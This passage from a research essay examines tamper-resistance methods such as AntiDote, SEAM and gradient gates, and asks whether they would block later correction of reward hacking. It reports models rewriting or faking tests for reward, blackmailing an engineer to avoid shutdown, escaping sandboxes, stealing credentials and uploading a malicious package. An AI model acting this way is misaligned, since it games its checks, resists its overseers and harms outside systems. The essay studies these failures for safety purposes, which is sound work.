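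Simulating fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, even in the supervised case. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) replaces the simulated attack with a second neural network, which reads the model's activations on a harmful prompt and produces a set of LoRA matrices to add to the model's weights. Training alternates between the two networks. The attacking network learns to produce matrices that make the model prefer a harmful answer to a safe one. Then the attacking network is held fixed while the model learns to prefer the safe answer even with the matrices in place. The model also trains on general tasks with the matrices removed, so that the attack doesn't distort what it learns from them. As with TAR, this general training protects the model's existing abilities but doesn't directly reward trainability.

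Sanyal and colleagues compared AntiDote with several earlier methods, including RepNoise, after fine-tuning on four standard tasks. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) introduced RepNoise, which raises the model's loss on harmful answers and pushes its activations on harmful text toward random noise. A third term in the training objective preserves performance on harmless text.

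| Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | General knowledge (MMLU) | School math (GSM8K) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Logic (PrOntoQA) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.2 | 35.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| AntiDote | 75.8 | 35.5 | 86.1 | 68.3 | 66.4 |
| TAR | 74.5 | 34.2 | 84.8 | 67.5 | 65.3 |
| RepNoise | 74.1 | 33.9 | 84.2 | 67.0 | 64.8 |

AntiDote matches ordinary fine-tuning in accuracy, and the other two methods fall short by about a point. The share of unsafe outputs averaged 6.3% with AntiDote and 15.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. However, the caption of the paper's results table describes the training data as benign, while the text says a fifth of it was harmful. If the text is right, AntiDote's accuracy is more impressive, but the experiment tested customization with contaminated data rather than benign customization.

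The table partly fills the gap in TAR's economics experiment because it includes an ordinary model. But Sanyal and colleagues don't report accuracy before fine-tuning alongside these figures, so TAR's 0.9-point deficit could mean that the protected model learned less, or that it learned just as much from a lower starting point. The final scores also don't measure how many steps each model needed.

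### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) use a method called SEAM to arrange the weights so that training on harmful data makes the model worse at everything else. They do this instead of trying to keep the attacker's loss high.

SEAM does this by controlling the angle between two gradients. Let $g_a$ be the gradient on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on benign ones. The self-destructive loss is the cosine of the angle between them:

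$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}} = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert\, \lVert g_b \rVert}.$$

Minimizing the cosine pushes the two gradients toward opposite directions, where the cosine is −1. A small training step on harmful data changes the benign loss by about $-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$, which is positive when the cosine is negative, so each step toward harmful answers damages the model's general abilities. The same formula applies in reverse, so ordinary customization on benign data should slightly raise the loss on harmful answers and move the model a little further from the behavior the developer wants to block.

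The complete loss has two more terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{up}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ raises the loss on harmful answers, so that an attacker has to train the model further to undo the protection and damages it more in the process. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.01, and trained Llama-2-7B for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 everyday instructions. After a strong attack, the protected model's answers consisted of short common words and punctuation in no sensible order.

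Their main test of harmless fine-tuning includes the comparison that TAR's lacks:

| Task | Unprotected model (%) | SEAM model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST2) | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Sorting news stories by topic (AGNEWS) | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| School math (GSM8K) | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 40.4 | 43.7 |

The first two tasks are easy, so the close scores on them are weak evidence about trainability. The SEAM model did slightly worse on math, which leaves the most room for improvement. The difference is 1.5 points on a score below 20, which could be noise or a modest real effect. As with AntiDote, the results include final accuracy but not the number of steps needed to reach it.

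In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on data much closer to the forbidden domain, 2,000 harmless prompts that sound sensitive. In a separate test, the share of safe prompts wrongly refused fell from 24% before training to 14% afterwards for the unprotected model, and from 16% to 8% for the SEAM model. The SEAM model still refused 98% of unsafe prompts, compared with 90% for the unprotected model, and its general scores didn't fall. Of the tests described here, this is the most encouraging for selective obstruction, because the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

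But this experiment used LoRA, which changes the model less than full fine-tuning. In the paper's other experiments, LoRA training on openly harmful data lowered the SEAM model's average general score only from about 51% to about 48%, whereas full fine-tuning at a high learning rate brought it below 30%. If LoRA barely triggers the damage even with harmful data, the absence of damage with sensitive but harmless data is weaker evidence than it looks.

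Wang and colleagues also tested training data in which a fifth of the examples were harmful and the rest were everyday instructions. The unprotected model's harmfulness score rose from 5.0 to 76.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the SEAM model's reached only 9.5 and its general score didn't change. A company with some bad examples in its data would apparently get a working model rather than the poor one TAR's developers warn about. They didn't measure how much the SEAM model had learned from the harmless examples.

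A user who did trigger the collapse couldn't repair it with more training. The researchers trained a collapsed model, whose average general score was 24.5%, on 10,000 everyday instructions for 50 epochs. Its score rose to 25.5%, compared with 51.6% for the original model. The user would have to go back to a copy saved before the collapse.

### Blocking the gradient

The Unidirectional Safety Gate, from *Gradient Immunity*, stops prohibited examples from contributing to training. To build it, the developers run about 100 harmful questions and answers through the model and collect the activations $h$ after its last main layer. They then build a fixed matrix $W$ from directions orthogonal to all of these activations, so $hW$ is close to zero for harmful examples but usually not for ordinary ones.

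Next they insert a layer that computes

$$O(h) = (h W h^{\top})\, h.$$

This only rescales $h$, and a second fixed layer undoes the rescaling so that the model's outputs stay the same. Every term in the gradient of $O(h)$ contains $hW$ or $hW^{\top}$, so the gradient vanishes for harmful examples. However, the second layer exactly reverses the first, so under the ordinary rules of calculus it would also restore the gradient. In practice, the software blocks the gradient with an explicit rule. It computes the ratio $\lVert hW \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$ for each example and discards the gradient if the ratio is below a threshold. The design therefore assumes that users can't remove this rule.

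The gate worked well against an attack that used the same 100 examples the developers had built it with. On one dataset, this harmful fine-tuning raised an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 74%, while the gated model's rate stayed at 1%.

The developers measured the effect on harmless users by counting how many safe examples got through the gate. On two datasets, all of them did. On BeaverTails, a harder dataset, only 79% got through for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and 69% for the Llama model. The discarded examples are unlikely to be a random sample, since they are the safe examples whose activations most resemble harmful ones. A user working on a sensitive but legitimate subject could lose the examples that matter most.

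The developers also trained the gated models on everyday instructions for four epochs, with a threshold that blocked 95% of harmful examples. Throughout training, the gate let through at least 95% of the safe examples in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and more than 75% in the sixth. These figures measure how many safe examples reached the model, not what it learned from them. The developers report no comparison with an ungated model's accuracy after the same training.

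The gate also becomes less selective as the list of prohibited examples grows. With more than a few dozen examples, the activations cover every direction and the exact construction of $W$ fails. An approximate version can handle more, but with enough examples the harmful and safe ratios overlap, so no threshold separates them. Reward hacks take many forms, so a developer would probably need a long list.

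The gate is called "unidirectional" because, for prohibited examples, activations flow forward as usual but no gradient flows back. The name can be misleading, because the gate blocks updates that would weaken a behavior as well as those that would strengthen it. If an example's activations fall in the protected region, the model learns nothing from it, even if the answer is right.

SafeGrad, from *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), does make that distinction. At each training step, the trainer computes the user's gradient $g_{\text{user}}$ and a second gradient $g_{\text{align}}$ from examples of safe behavior. If the two conflict, meaning that $g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{align}} < 0$, the trainer removes the conflicting part:

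$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\lVert g_{\text{align}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{align}}.$$

If the user's gradient and the alignment gradient $g_{\text{align}}$ don't conflict, the user's gradient stays unchanged. The trainer then adds some of the alignment gradient to the update. A version for reward hacking could compute $g_{\text{align}}$ from honest answers to tasks on which the model can cheat.

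This is a true one-way block, but it is part of the training procedure, not the weights. A developer can apply it in its own training runs or in a fine-tuning service, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) states that methods of this kind often double or triple the computation needed for training, because they need a second gradient at every step.

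### When wanted training overlaps with hacking

The difference between a one-way and a two-way block matters most when the wanted and unwanted gradients are closely related. The numbers that follow are an illustration, not measurements from any model. Let $c$ be the cosine between the gradient for some desired training and the gradient for learning to hack. Suppose that a block removes the hacking direction from every update, whichever way the update points. After a small step, the fraction of the progress on the desired task that remains is

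$$1 - c^2.$$

If $c = -0.8$, the desired training mostly moves the model away from hacking, but the block still removes 64% of its progress. A one-way block, which acts only when an update would strengthen hacking, would remove none of it.

A larger learning rate could recover some of the lost progress. With 36% remaining, a rate about 2.8 times higher would restore the original progress, provided that training stayed stable. At a cosine of −1, no progress would remain, so a higher rate would not help.

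One-way blocks also slow useful learning when the cosine is positive. For example, learning to edit files and run tests makes a model better at both programming and tampering with tests. If the gradients for the two had a cosine of 0.8, a one-way block would leave only 36% of the progress, the same as a two-way block. Similar conflicts seem to be common. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which describes another method for safe fine-tuning, finds that the gradient for the user's task opposes the safety gradient in a large fraction of training steps.

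When $c$ is close to zero, both kinds of block leave nearly all of the progress intact. At $c = 0.1$, 99% remains. Economics text and hazardous biology may well be close to this case, since they differ in vocabulary, subject and the facts to be learned. Honest and hacked solutions to a programming task, however, share the prompt, the programming language, most of the code and often the test file. TAR's economics result is therefore a poor guide to whether a similar method could block hacking and still let a company train the model on programming.

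Sharing the same prompts may itself be a problem. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified setting in which a user trains a linear model on top of fixed features. The condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, and training is slower when it is higher. A developer would want features that give harmful data a high condition number and other data a low one.

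Suppose the inputs have two features. In the harmless data, the curvatures along them are 100 and 1, for a condition number of 100. In the harmful data, they are 2 and 1, for a condition number of 2. If the developer shrinks the first feature by a factor of ten, its curvature falls by a factor of 100 in both datasets. This makes harmless training easier, because the curvatures become 1 and 1, which is ideal, and harmful training harder, because they become 0.02 and 1, for a condition number of 50.

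Zheng and colleagues argue that this is impossible when the main directions of variation in the two datasets line up perfectly. That is slightly too strong, because the directions line up in the example above and it is still possible, since the curvatures along them are in different enough proportions. But if the proportions also match, any change of features affects both datasets equally. In this setting the curvature depends only on the inputs, so two datasets with the same prompts and different answers, one honest and one hacked, would have identical condition numbers whatever the developer did.

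Language models aren't linear, and their input at each token includes the answer so far, so their activations for honest and hacked solutions diverge once the text of the solutions differs. The result is a reason to doubt methods that recognize what to block mainly from the prompt. It also suggests that a developer should collect examples that show the cheating itself, such as the lines that overwrite a test.

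A related limit appears when a trainer tries to suppress hacks without slowing the growth of the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker accepts some hacks by mistake. It derives a correction that pushes against only those hacks that an audit has found. The correction omits any part that lies along the checker's own gradient, so the acceptance rate keeps rising as fast as before. If the cosine between the hacking gradient and the checker's gradient is 0.8, the correction keeps 36% of its force against the hacks (1 − 0.8²). If the two gradients are parallel, the correction has no force left, and the trainer can't suppress the hacks without also slowing the growth of the reward.

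One experiment shows the trade-off in reward hacking, although it also constrains the training procedure and not the weights. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) restricts updates to a few trusted directions taken from a clean training run. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was hacking within about 50 steps, and its true reward peaked at 0.505 before falling to zero by the end of the second epoch. Hacking had not taken over by step 200 with five or ten trusted directions, or by step 400 with one. But the single direction also limited what else the model could learn, and five or ten directions preserved more of the true reward. The trainer could add directions when the restriction proved too tight, which a user who receives an already obstructed model can't do.

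## Correcting reward hacking again after obstruction

Obstruction is useful only if the model's current behavior is worth protecting. With reward hacking, developers may find out later that it wasn't. The earlier correction may have been incomplete, so the model still rewrites tests in situations nobody checked. The model may learn a hack nobody knew about when the developers built the obstruction. Or the developers may have had the wrong idea of good behavior and trained the model toward it.

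The reason a model needs correcting again affects which direction the next round of training must move it. Removing a leftover hack moves the model further from hacking, so a one-way block should allow it. A new hack may fall outside the examples used to build a selective method, in which case the method doesn't prevent the hack and may not interfere much with correcting it. A mistaken standard is harder to correct. Suppose developers train a coding model never to edit test files, then find that it won't fix tests that are plainly wrong. Teaching it to edit test files in some circumstances closely resembles teaching the original hack, so even a perfect one-way block would resist it. General obstruction slows training in all three cases.

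### First corrections that fell short

In fictional tests where Anthropic's Claude 4 models worked as agents, using tools and acting with little supervision, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues now attribute this largely to gaps in the safety training, not to other training that had encouraged such behavior. Most of the training meant to make the models harmless consisted of chat conversations, and none of it involved agentic work. Chat data had been enough when people used the models mostly for chat.

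The researchers tried to correct the misaligned behavior by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant always turned down a temptation very similar to those in the tests. This reduced the rate of misaligned behavior, averaged over three tests, only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant more often explained its ethical reasons for declining reduced the rate to about 3%.

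Good scores on such tests can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training included scenarios of this kind, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had never trained on such scenarios. A developer who obstructed Sonnet 4.5 because of its blackmail score would have been protecting a fix that worked less well outside situations similar to its training.

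Blackmail isn't reward hacking, and Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it. But leftover reward hacking can be easy to miss too. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew had loopholes. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or in which no misbehavior would earn a high score. A developer who relied on such tests could decide that a correction had worked and then obstruct a model that still hacked.

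### A fault that auditing missed

In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, while repeatedly reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

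Anthropic admitted that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It found one of the incidents, from January, only in August because its first search of the transcripts had missed it. An obstruction applied at release would have been in place for months by then.

Anthropic found no single cause, but there are signs of a link to reward hacking. It suspects that hacking is the main reason some of its models try to escape their sandboxes more often than others. It also found mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes. In 42% of those, the model broke a rule, reasoning that the tests wouldn't check for it.

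One of Anthropic's training decisions comes close to a mistaken idea of good behavior. The company had built a few environments to teach models appropriate limits. In one type, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments, and another without them but with a penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy, so Anthropic released the second version. It now considers this a mistake, and no longer thinks the environments were particularly to blame for the laziness.

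Later training changes appear to have reduced the problem. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Those newer models differ from Mythos 5 in many ways, so a more controlled comparison is better evidence. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint (a saved copy) midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using a wider set of alignment environments. The average score for biased reasoning, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, fell from 5.2 at the checkpoint to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same checkpoint, scored 4.1.

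That comparison was possible because reinforcement learning could still change the checkpoint. If Anthropic had obstructed the model at that point to protect what it had learned, the additional environments might have had much less effect.

### What correction demands of a model

The reward-hacking experiment in *Correct, Don't Delete* showed that taking the hacks out of the training data is not enough to correct a model. Its author, Jacob Epifano, trained copies of Qwen2.5-14B on different versions of a published dataset that pairs each task with a cheating answer and a good-faith one. A judge model then scored the copies' answers to 150 new tasks.

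| Training data | Average hacking score (0 to 100) | Answers scoring 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 20.9 | 12% |
| All 605 cheating answers | 63.5 | 71% |
| 151 cheating answers deleted | about 63 | 71% |
| 151 replaced with honest answers to the same tasks | about 42 | 39% |
| 151 deleted, with 151 honest answers to other tasks added | about 41 | 36% |

With only three training runs for each version, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between replacing and deleting is about 8 to 34 points. The reduction fell just short of Epifano's preset target of undoing half the increase that the cheating answers had caused. The tasks come from 34 templates, so the new tasks closely resembled those in training, and the result may not extend to unfamiliar hacks.

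This experiment changed the data before the model had learned to hack, so it doesn't measure how well honest answers repair a model that already hacks. It does suggest that repairing such a model requires it to learn from honest answers to tasks where cheating is possible, and that an obstructed model that can't learn from them would keep hacking.

Another experiment in the same paper does repair an existing fault, but in a model trained on bad medical advice, not a reward hacker. After that training, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to a set of mostly unrelated questions were misaligned. Epifano then trained it for another 107 steps on one of three kinds of data. Corrected answers to the original medical questions reduced the rate to 2.4%, correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5%, and ordinary chat data reduced it only to 14.9%. Epifano didn't test whether these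 repairs would last under further training.

The losses during the repair may explain why the medical data worked better. At the first step, the loss was about 1.5 on both kinds of medical answers but only 0.6 on the chat data, which the model already predicted well. Epifano interprets this to mean that the useful signal comes from material the model gets wrong. For a model that hacks its tests, that material is programming tasks with hackable tests, the same tasks a selective method would try to cover.

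Correction also tends to take many attempts. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many versions of a dataset was one of the most important parts of their work, and they did most of this testing with supervised fine-tuning because it was fast. An obstruction that only slowed each attempt could still do harm, because a team would have time to try fewer versions.

### Why a selective block may catch the correction

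The most direct way to correct a hack is to train the model on honest answers to the same prompts that taught the hack. These examples share so much with the hacks that their gradients are likely to overlap with the hacks' gradients. The gate from *Gradient Immunity*, for example, might discard an honest answer too, however often the developer repeats it.

On a trainable model, correction with different prompts seems to work about as well as correction with the original ones. In Epifano's reward-hacking experiment, honest answers to other tasks did as much as honest answers to the original tasks, and the medical repair gave the same result. But a good selective method should also cover prompts that its developers never saw, which is the generalization condition in the immunization framework. The better a method meets that condition, the fewer suitable prompts are left for correction.

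Corrective training on unrelated subjects might avoid the block, but it may not reduce reward hacking. In a further medical experiment, Epifano left all the bad advice in the training data and added careful answers to questions about subjects such as bicycles and pets. This reduced broad misalignment about 64% as much as correcting a quarter of the medical answers did, but the medical advice didn't measurably improve. Unrelated corrections might likewise do little to reduce reward hacking in a model trained to hack, because the hacking is more like the bad medical advice than like the broad misalignment that was its side effect.

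Anthropic's alignment environments would have the same problem. The company makes some of them by altering an ordinary training task so that it has no legitimate solution. A selective method trained to recognize hacks on the ordinary task might well respond to the altered task in the same way.

SEAM, which makes harmful training damage the model, could cause a different problem. Wang and colleagues used harmful prompts to build in this effect, and at the same time they trained the model on refusals to those prompts written by GPT-4o. SEAM therefore includes a correction on the same prompts it protects, but only for faults the developers already know about.

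The effect of a later correction depends on its gradient, $g_c$. If SEAM has made the harmful gradient $g_a$ and the benign gradient $g_b$ point in exactly opposite directions, a small corrective step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the benign loss by about

$$-\eta\, g_c \cdot g_b = \eta\kappa\, g_c \cdot g_a,$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive number. A correction whose gradient is similar to that of the hack will therefore damage the model's general abilities, just as an attack would.

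Whether the gradients are similar depends on how much of their text the honest and hacked answers share. As a simplified illustration, let the hack's gradient be $s + d$ and the honest answer's be $s - d$, where $s$ comes from the shared text, $d$ comes from the text that differs, and the two are at right angles. Then

$$g_c \cdot g_a = \lVert s \rVert^2 - \lVert d \rVert^2.$$

If the shared part is larger, the correction triggers the trap. The developer could avoid this by computing the loss only on the passages that differ, which reduces the correction's gradient to $-d$ and makes the product negative. Training on pairs, rewarding the honest answer and penalizing the hacked one, also cancels the shared part. Real gradients won't separate this cleanly, and nobody seems to have tried this on a SEAM model, but the format of the corrective data could matter as much as the amount.

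AntiDote may interfere less, because a later correction on similar prompts would push in the direction that its own training already favors.

### The cost of correcting a trainable model

Ordinary models can be corrected very quickly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a model became broadly misaligned after training on vulnerable code. Fine-tuning it on a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment, even when the answers came from a different domain. *Correct, Don't Delete* reports that one of these repairs took no more than 35 steps. It also cites a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in which apparently rapid repairs largely disappeared once the researchers matched answer lengths, so some of the speed may be an artifact of measurement. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also warns that so little training may not correct other kinds of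 misbehavior.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, provide figures for reward hacking. They gave the work of correction to AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, looked at the results and tried again. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score of 1 the method had closed:

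$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on any one of them scored zero overall.

The reward-hacking benchmarks tested, among other things, whether Qwen3.5-2B would exploit a reward it could see and whether it would tamper with the rubric used to grade it. After the agents had proposed 44 methods, the best had closed 96% of the gap. It also reduced reward hacking on text-adventure games the agents never saw, and on a model twice as large.

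The correction may have reduced the model's ability somewhat, since its score on school math fell by 10 points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability, but they used too few questions to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues also tried a much larger model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on it in around 60 hours. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an audit covering ten kinds of misbehavior, compared with 72% for the released version. They didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is when a developer would most want protection against relearning.

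All of these were ordinary, trainable models. Forty-four half-hour attempts take 22 hours of processor time. If DLR-Lock multiplied that by 6.4, as it did in its developers' test on Wikipedia text, they would take about 141 hours. The increase would matter little to a large company, but a locked model might still stop improving before the correction was complete.

SpecDef could be a much bigger obstacle. The agents' best method for correcting deception used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. That is higher than any rate in SpecDef's main experiment, where the stronger setting made every run diverge. The models and the kind of fine-tuning were different, but a search for a correction under those conditions might produce mostly broken models.

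A developer who keeps an unobstructed copy can avoid most of these problems by correcting that copy, obstructing it and releasing the result. People who have only the published weights can't do this. A saved copy is also less useful to a developer who obstructs a model partway through training to stop hacking from returning at a later stage. Going back to the copy would discard everything the model had learned since.

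### An experiment to measure the effect

No published study appears to have tried to correct a known fault in an obstructed model. The closest evidence comes from unobstructed models. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), researchers made models unsafe with various fine-tuning methods and then tried to make them safe again. For Llama 3.1, the repair generally worked about equally well after LoRA and three other methods, but after IA3 or DPO it sometimes made the model less safe. How a model became misaligned can therefore affect its later correction, even if nobody tried to make correction difficult.

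*Alignment Inertia* (2026) studies models whose trained behavior persists when an operator, such as a company deploying the model, instructs them to follow a different policy. LoRA fine-tuning didn't reliably overcome this persistence and sometimes made it worse. Since some resistance is normal even without obstruction, an experiment on obstruction needs an unobstructed model for comparison.

Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle would be a good setting for this experiment because researchers can count hacks exactly, and a model can hack it in at least two ways, by overwriting the test file or by changing the target number.

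1. Train a model until it uses both hacks. Then correct the overwriting almost completely, but stop while the model still changes the target number in about 20% of its attempts.
2. Save this model as the comparison, and make obstructed copies with SpecDef, DLR-Lock and a selective method. Make two selective versions, one built only from examples of overwriting and the other from examples of both hacks.
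3. Train every copy on the same honest answers, and count the steps until the model changes the target number in fewer than 2% of attempts on new puzzles. The true reward must not fall in the meantime.
4. Starting again from the models in step 2, reward hacking and count the steps until overwriting returns to a chosen level.

The two counts give two ratios. Let $C$ be the number of steps needed to correct an obstructed model divided by the number for the comparison model, and let $R$ be the same ratio for relearning. The developer wants $R$ to be large and $C$ to be close to 1, so a simple measure of selectivity is

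$$S = \frac{R}{C}.$$

If obstruction increases relearning from 100 steps to 2,000, and correction from 100 to 150, then $R = 20$, $C = 1.5$ and $S$ is about 13. General obstruction should give an $S$ near 1. An $S$ below 1 would mean the method protects the leftover hack better than the correction. The researchers should calculate the same ratios in computing time, because DLR-Lock also makes each step slower.

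The two selective versions would separate two of the situations in which a model needs more correction. Changing the target number is a new hack for the version built only from overwriting and a leftover hack for the version built from both. A further test could cover a mistaken standard by giving the models puzzles in which the test file contains a real error and the user asks the model to fix it. The correct response is then to edit a file that the earlier training taught the model to leave alone.

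Several details could change the result. Each model needs its own learning-rate search, with the same number of trials, because a rate that suits the comparison model may break an obstructed one. Runs should continue for a while after the loss jumps, in case the model recovers. The corrective data should include answers to the original prompts, answers to new prompts, and pairs of honest and hacked answers. Three training runs per condition would probably be too few, given how wide the interval was in Epifano's reward-hacking experiment.

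The researchers should also repeat step 4 on the models that step 3 successfully corrected. If hacking then returned as quickly as in the comparison model, the correction would have removed the obstruction, and the developer would have to reapply the obstruction after every correction.

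## Capability updates through further reinforcement learning

A developer who corrects a model with written examples chooses the answers it learns from. In a capability update through reinforcement learning, a scoring program determines which of the model's own answers to reinforce. If that program accepts a hack, the same run teaches the model both programming and cheating. Updating a copy without the resistance to retraining doesn't solve this, because the hacking arises during the update.

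Some coding tests accept wrong solutions, so a developer who relies on test scores may overestimate how much an update has taught the model. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked for tasks with such tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software repairs, it lists 28 tasks that the model Sonnet 5.5 could hack. Across 134 public submissions, the pass rate on those tasks was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Most of that gap has to do with which tasks Sonnet 5.5 could pass at all, and only a modest part is due to hackability.

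### One step of training

Wu and Tang trained their models with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. Each step has four parts:

1. The model receives 16 puzzles and writes 16 programs for each, 256 in all.
2. The environment runs every program and gives half a point for compiling and three more for passing the tests.
3. The trainer compares each program with the others for the same puzzle. If program $i$ scores $R_i$, and the 16 scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is
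$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$
4. The trainer changes the weights to make programs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose one of the 16 programs solves the puzzle, one replaces the tests with a print statement, and the other 14 compile but fail. The honest solution and the hack both score 3.5, and the failures score 0.5. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.99, so the honest solution and the hack each have an advantage of about 2.65, and the update reinforces them equally.

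Small differences in frequency then grow. If seven programs hack, one solves the puzzle and eight fail, each of the eight rewarded programs has an advantage of 1, so hacking gets seven times as much total reinforcement as honest solving. Once all 16 programs hack successfully, their scores are identical and every advantage is zero, so the model can't learn anything more about programming from that puzzle, even though its reward is perfect. In a language-model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the checker's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell.

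A hack can also spread from puzzle to puzzle more easily than a solution can, because the same print statement works on every LeetCode problem, whereas a correct program usually solves only one. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies this effect with a checker that accepts certain wrong answers as well as the right one. The paper varies how many prompts share an accepted wrong answer while keeping the overall false acceptance rate fixed. Sharing can suppress hacking as well as amplify it, so a model won't necessarily learn a hack just because it works everywhere. This may help explain why some earlier studies found that reinforcement learning tolerated checker error rates of up to 20%, while others, including Khalifa and colleagues', found that it greatly amplified cheating.

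Capability updates are the hardest case for obstruction because the same training signal reinforces both skill and hacking. Honest and hacked programs already share prompts and much of their code, and during these updates they also receive the same reward in the same training step.

### How the second hack differed from the first

Wu and Tang's models hacked, went back to solving problems honestly, and then hacked again. Examples of their code show how the hack changed. At step 5, Phi-4-mini wrote a program to decide whether two strings are exactly one edit apart, along with a test function containing three checks. One check required the program to answer "no" for "abc" and "abdc", which is wrong because inserting a "d" turns the first into the second. The program failed that check and earned only the half point for compiling.

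By step 100, the same model was writing a test function that printed "All tests pass" without checking anything, and it earned the full 3.5 points. Llama-3.2-3B did much the same. Its program for a puzzle about the minimum number of swaps needed to rearrange a string could return only 0 or −1, but it also earned full reward.

The pattern appeared in five runs with different random seeds for both models. Wu and Tang attribute the return to hacking to a shortage of honest reward. To test this, they replaced the medium and hard puzzles with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly and never went back to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking. They also capped the number of correct programs that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the cap was lower.

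The result with the cap suggests a danger in obstruction. A selective method that overlaps with ordinary programming would slow honest learning, which might have a similar effect to lowering the cap. If the method also failed to cover some hack, the model would gain more from finding that hack, and honest solutions would compete with it less. The effect of general obstruction is harder to predict because it should also slow the learning of the hack.

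### What blocking the first hack would have done

If the developers had built a selective obstruction from the failed hacks in the first ten steps, it might not have blocked the later print-statement hack. The early examples contain specific inputs and expected outputs, which the later hack doesn't need. But both kinds of hack define a function named `run_tests`, so a method that learned this shared feature could have blocked both. Published work gives little basis for predicting which feature a method would learn.

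A broad block could also make it harder to teach the model to write good tests, which a capability update might well include. The block would be built from the early hacks. Apart from replacing the official tests, these hacks look like ordinary programming practice, since programmers are supposed to write checks for their own code.

Blocking the first hack would also have achieved little by itself. A program that failed its own checks earned no more reward than one that failed without hacking, so training was already discouraging this behavior. The hack that needed blocking was the print-statement hack, which became common only after about step 25.

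Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly attempted honest solutions, but they still solved few puzzles and the environment still accepted rewritten tests. A developer who measured hacking then might have wrongly concluded that the problem had gone away. An obstruction applied at that point would have had to prevent a hack that the developer hadn't yet seen.

### Penalizing change during training

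A different approach is to limit how far the model's behavior can move during the update. Many reinforcement-learning methods include a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities differ from those of the starting model. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the starting model, the trainer maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0),$$

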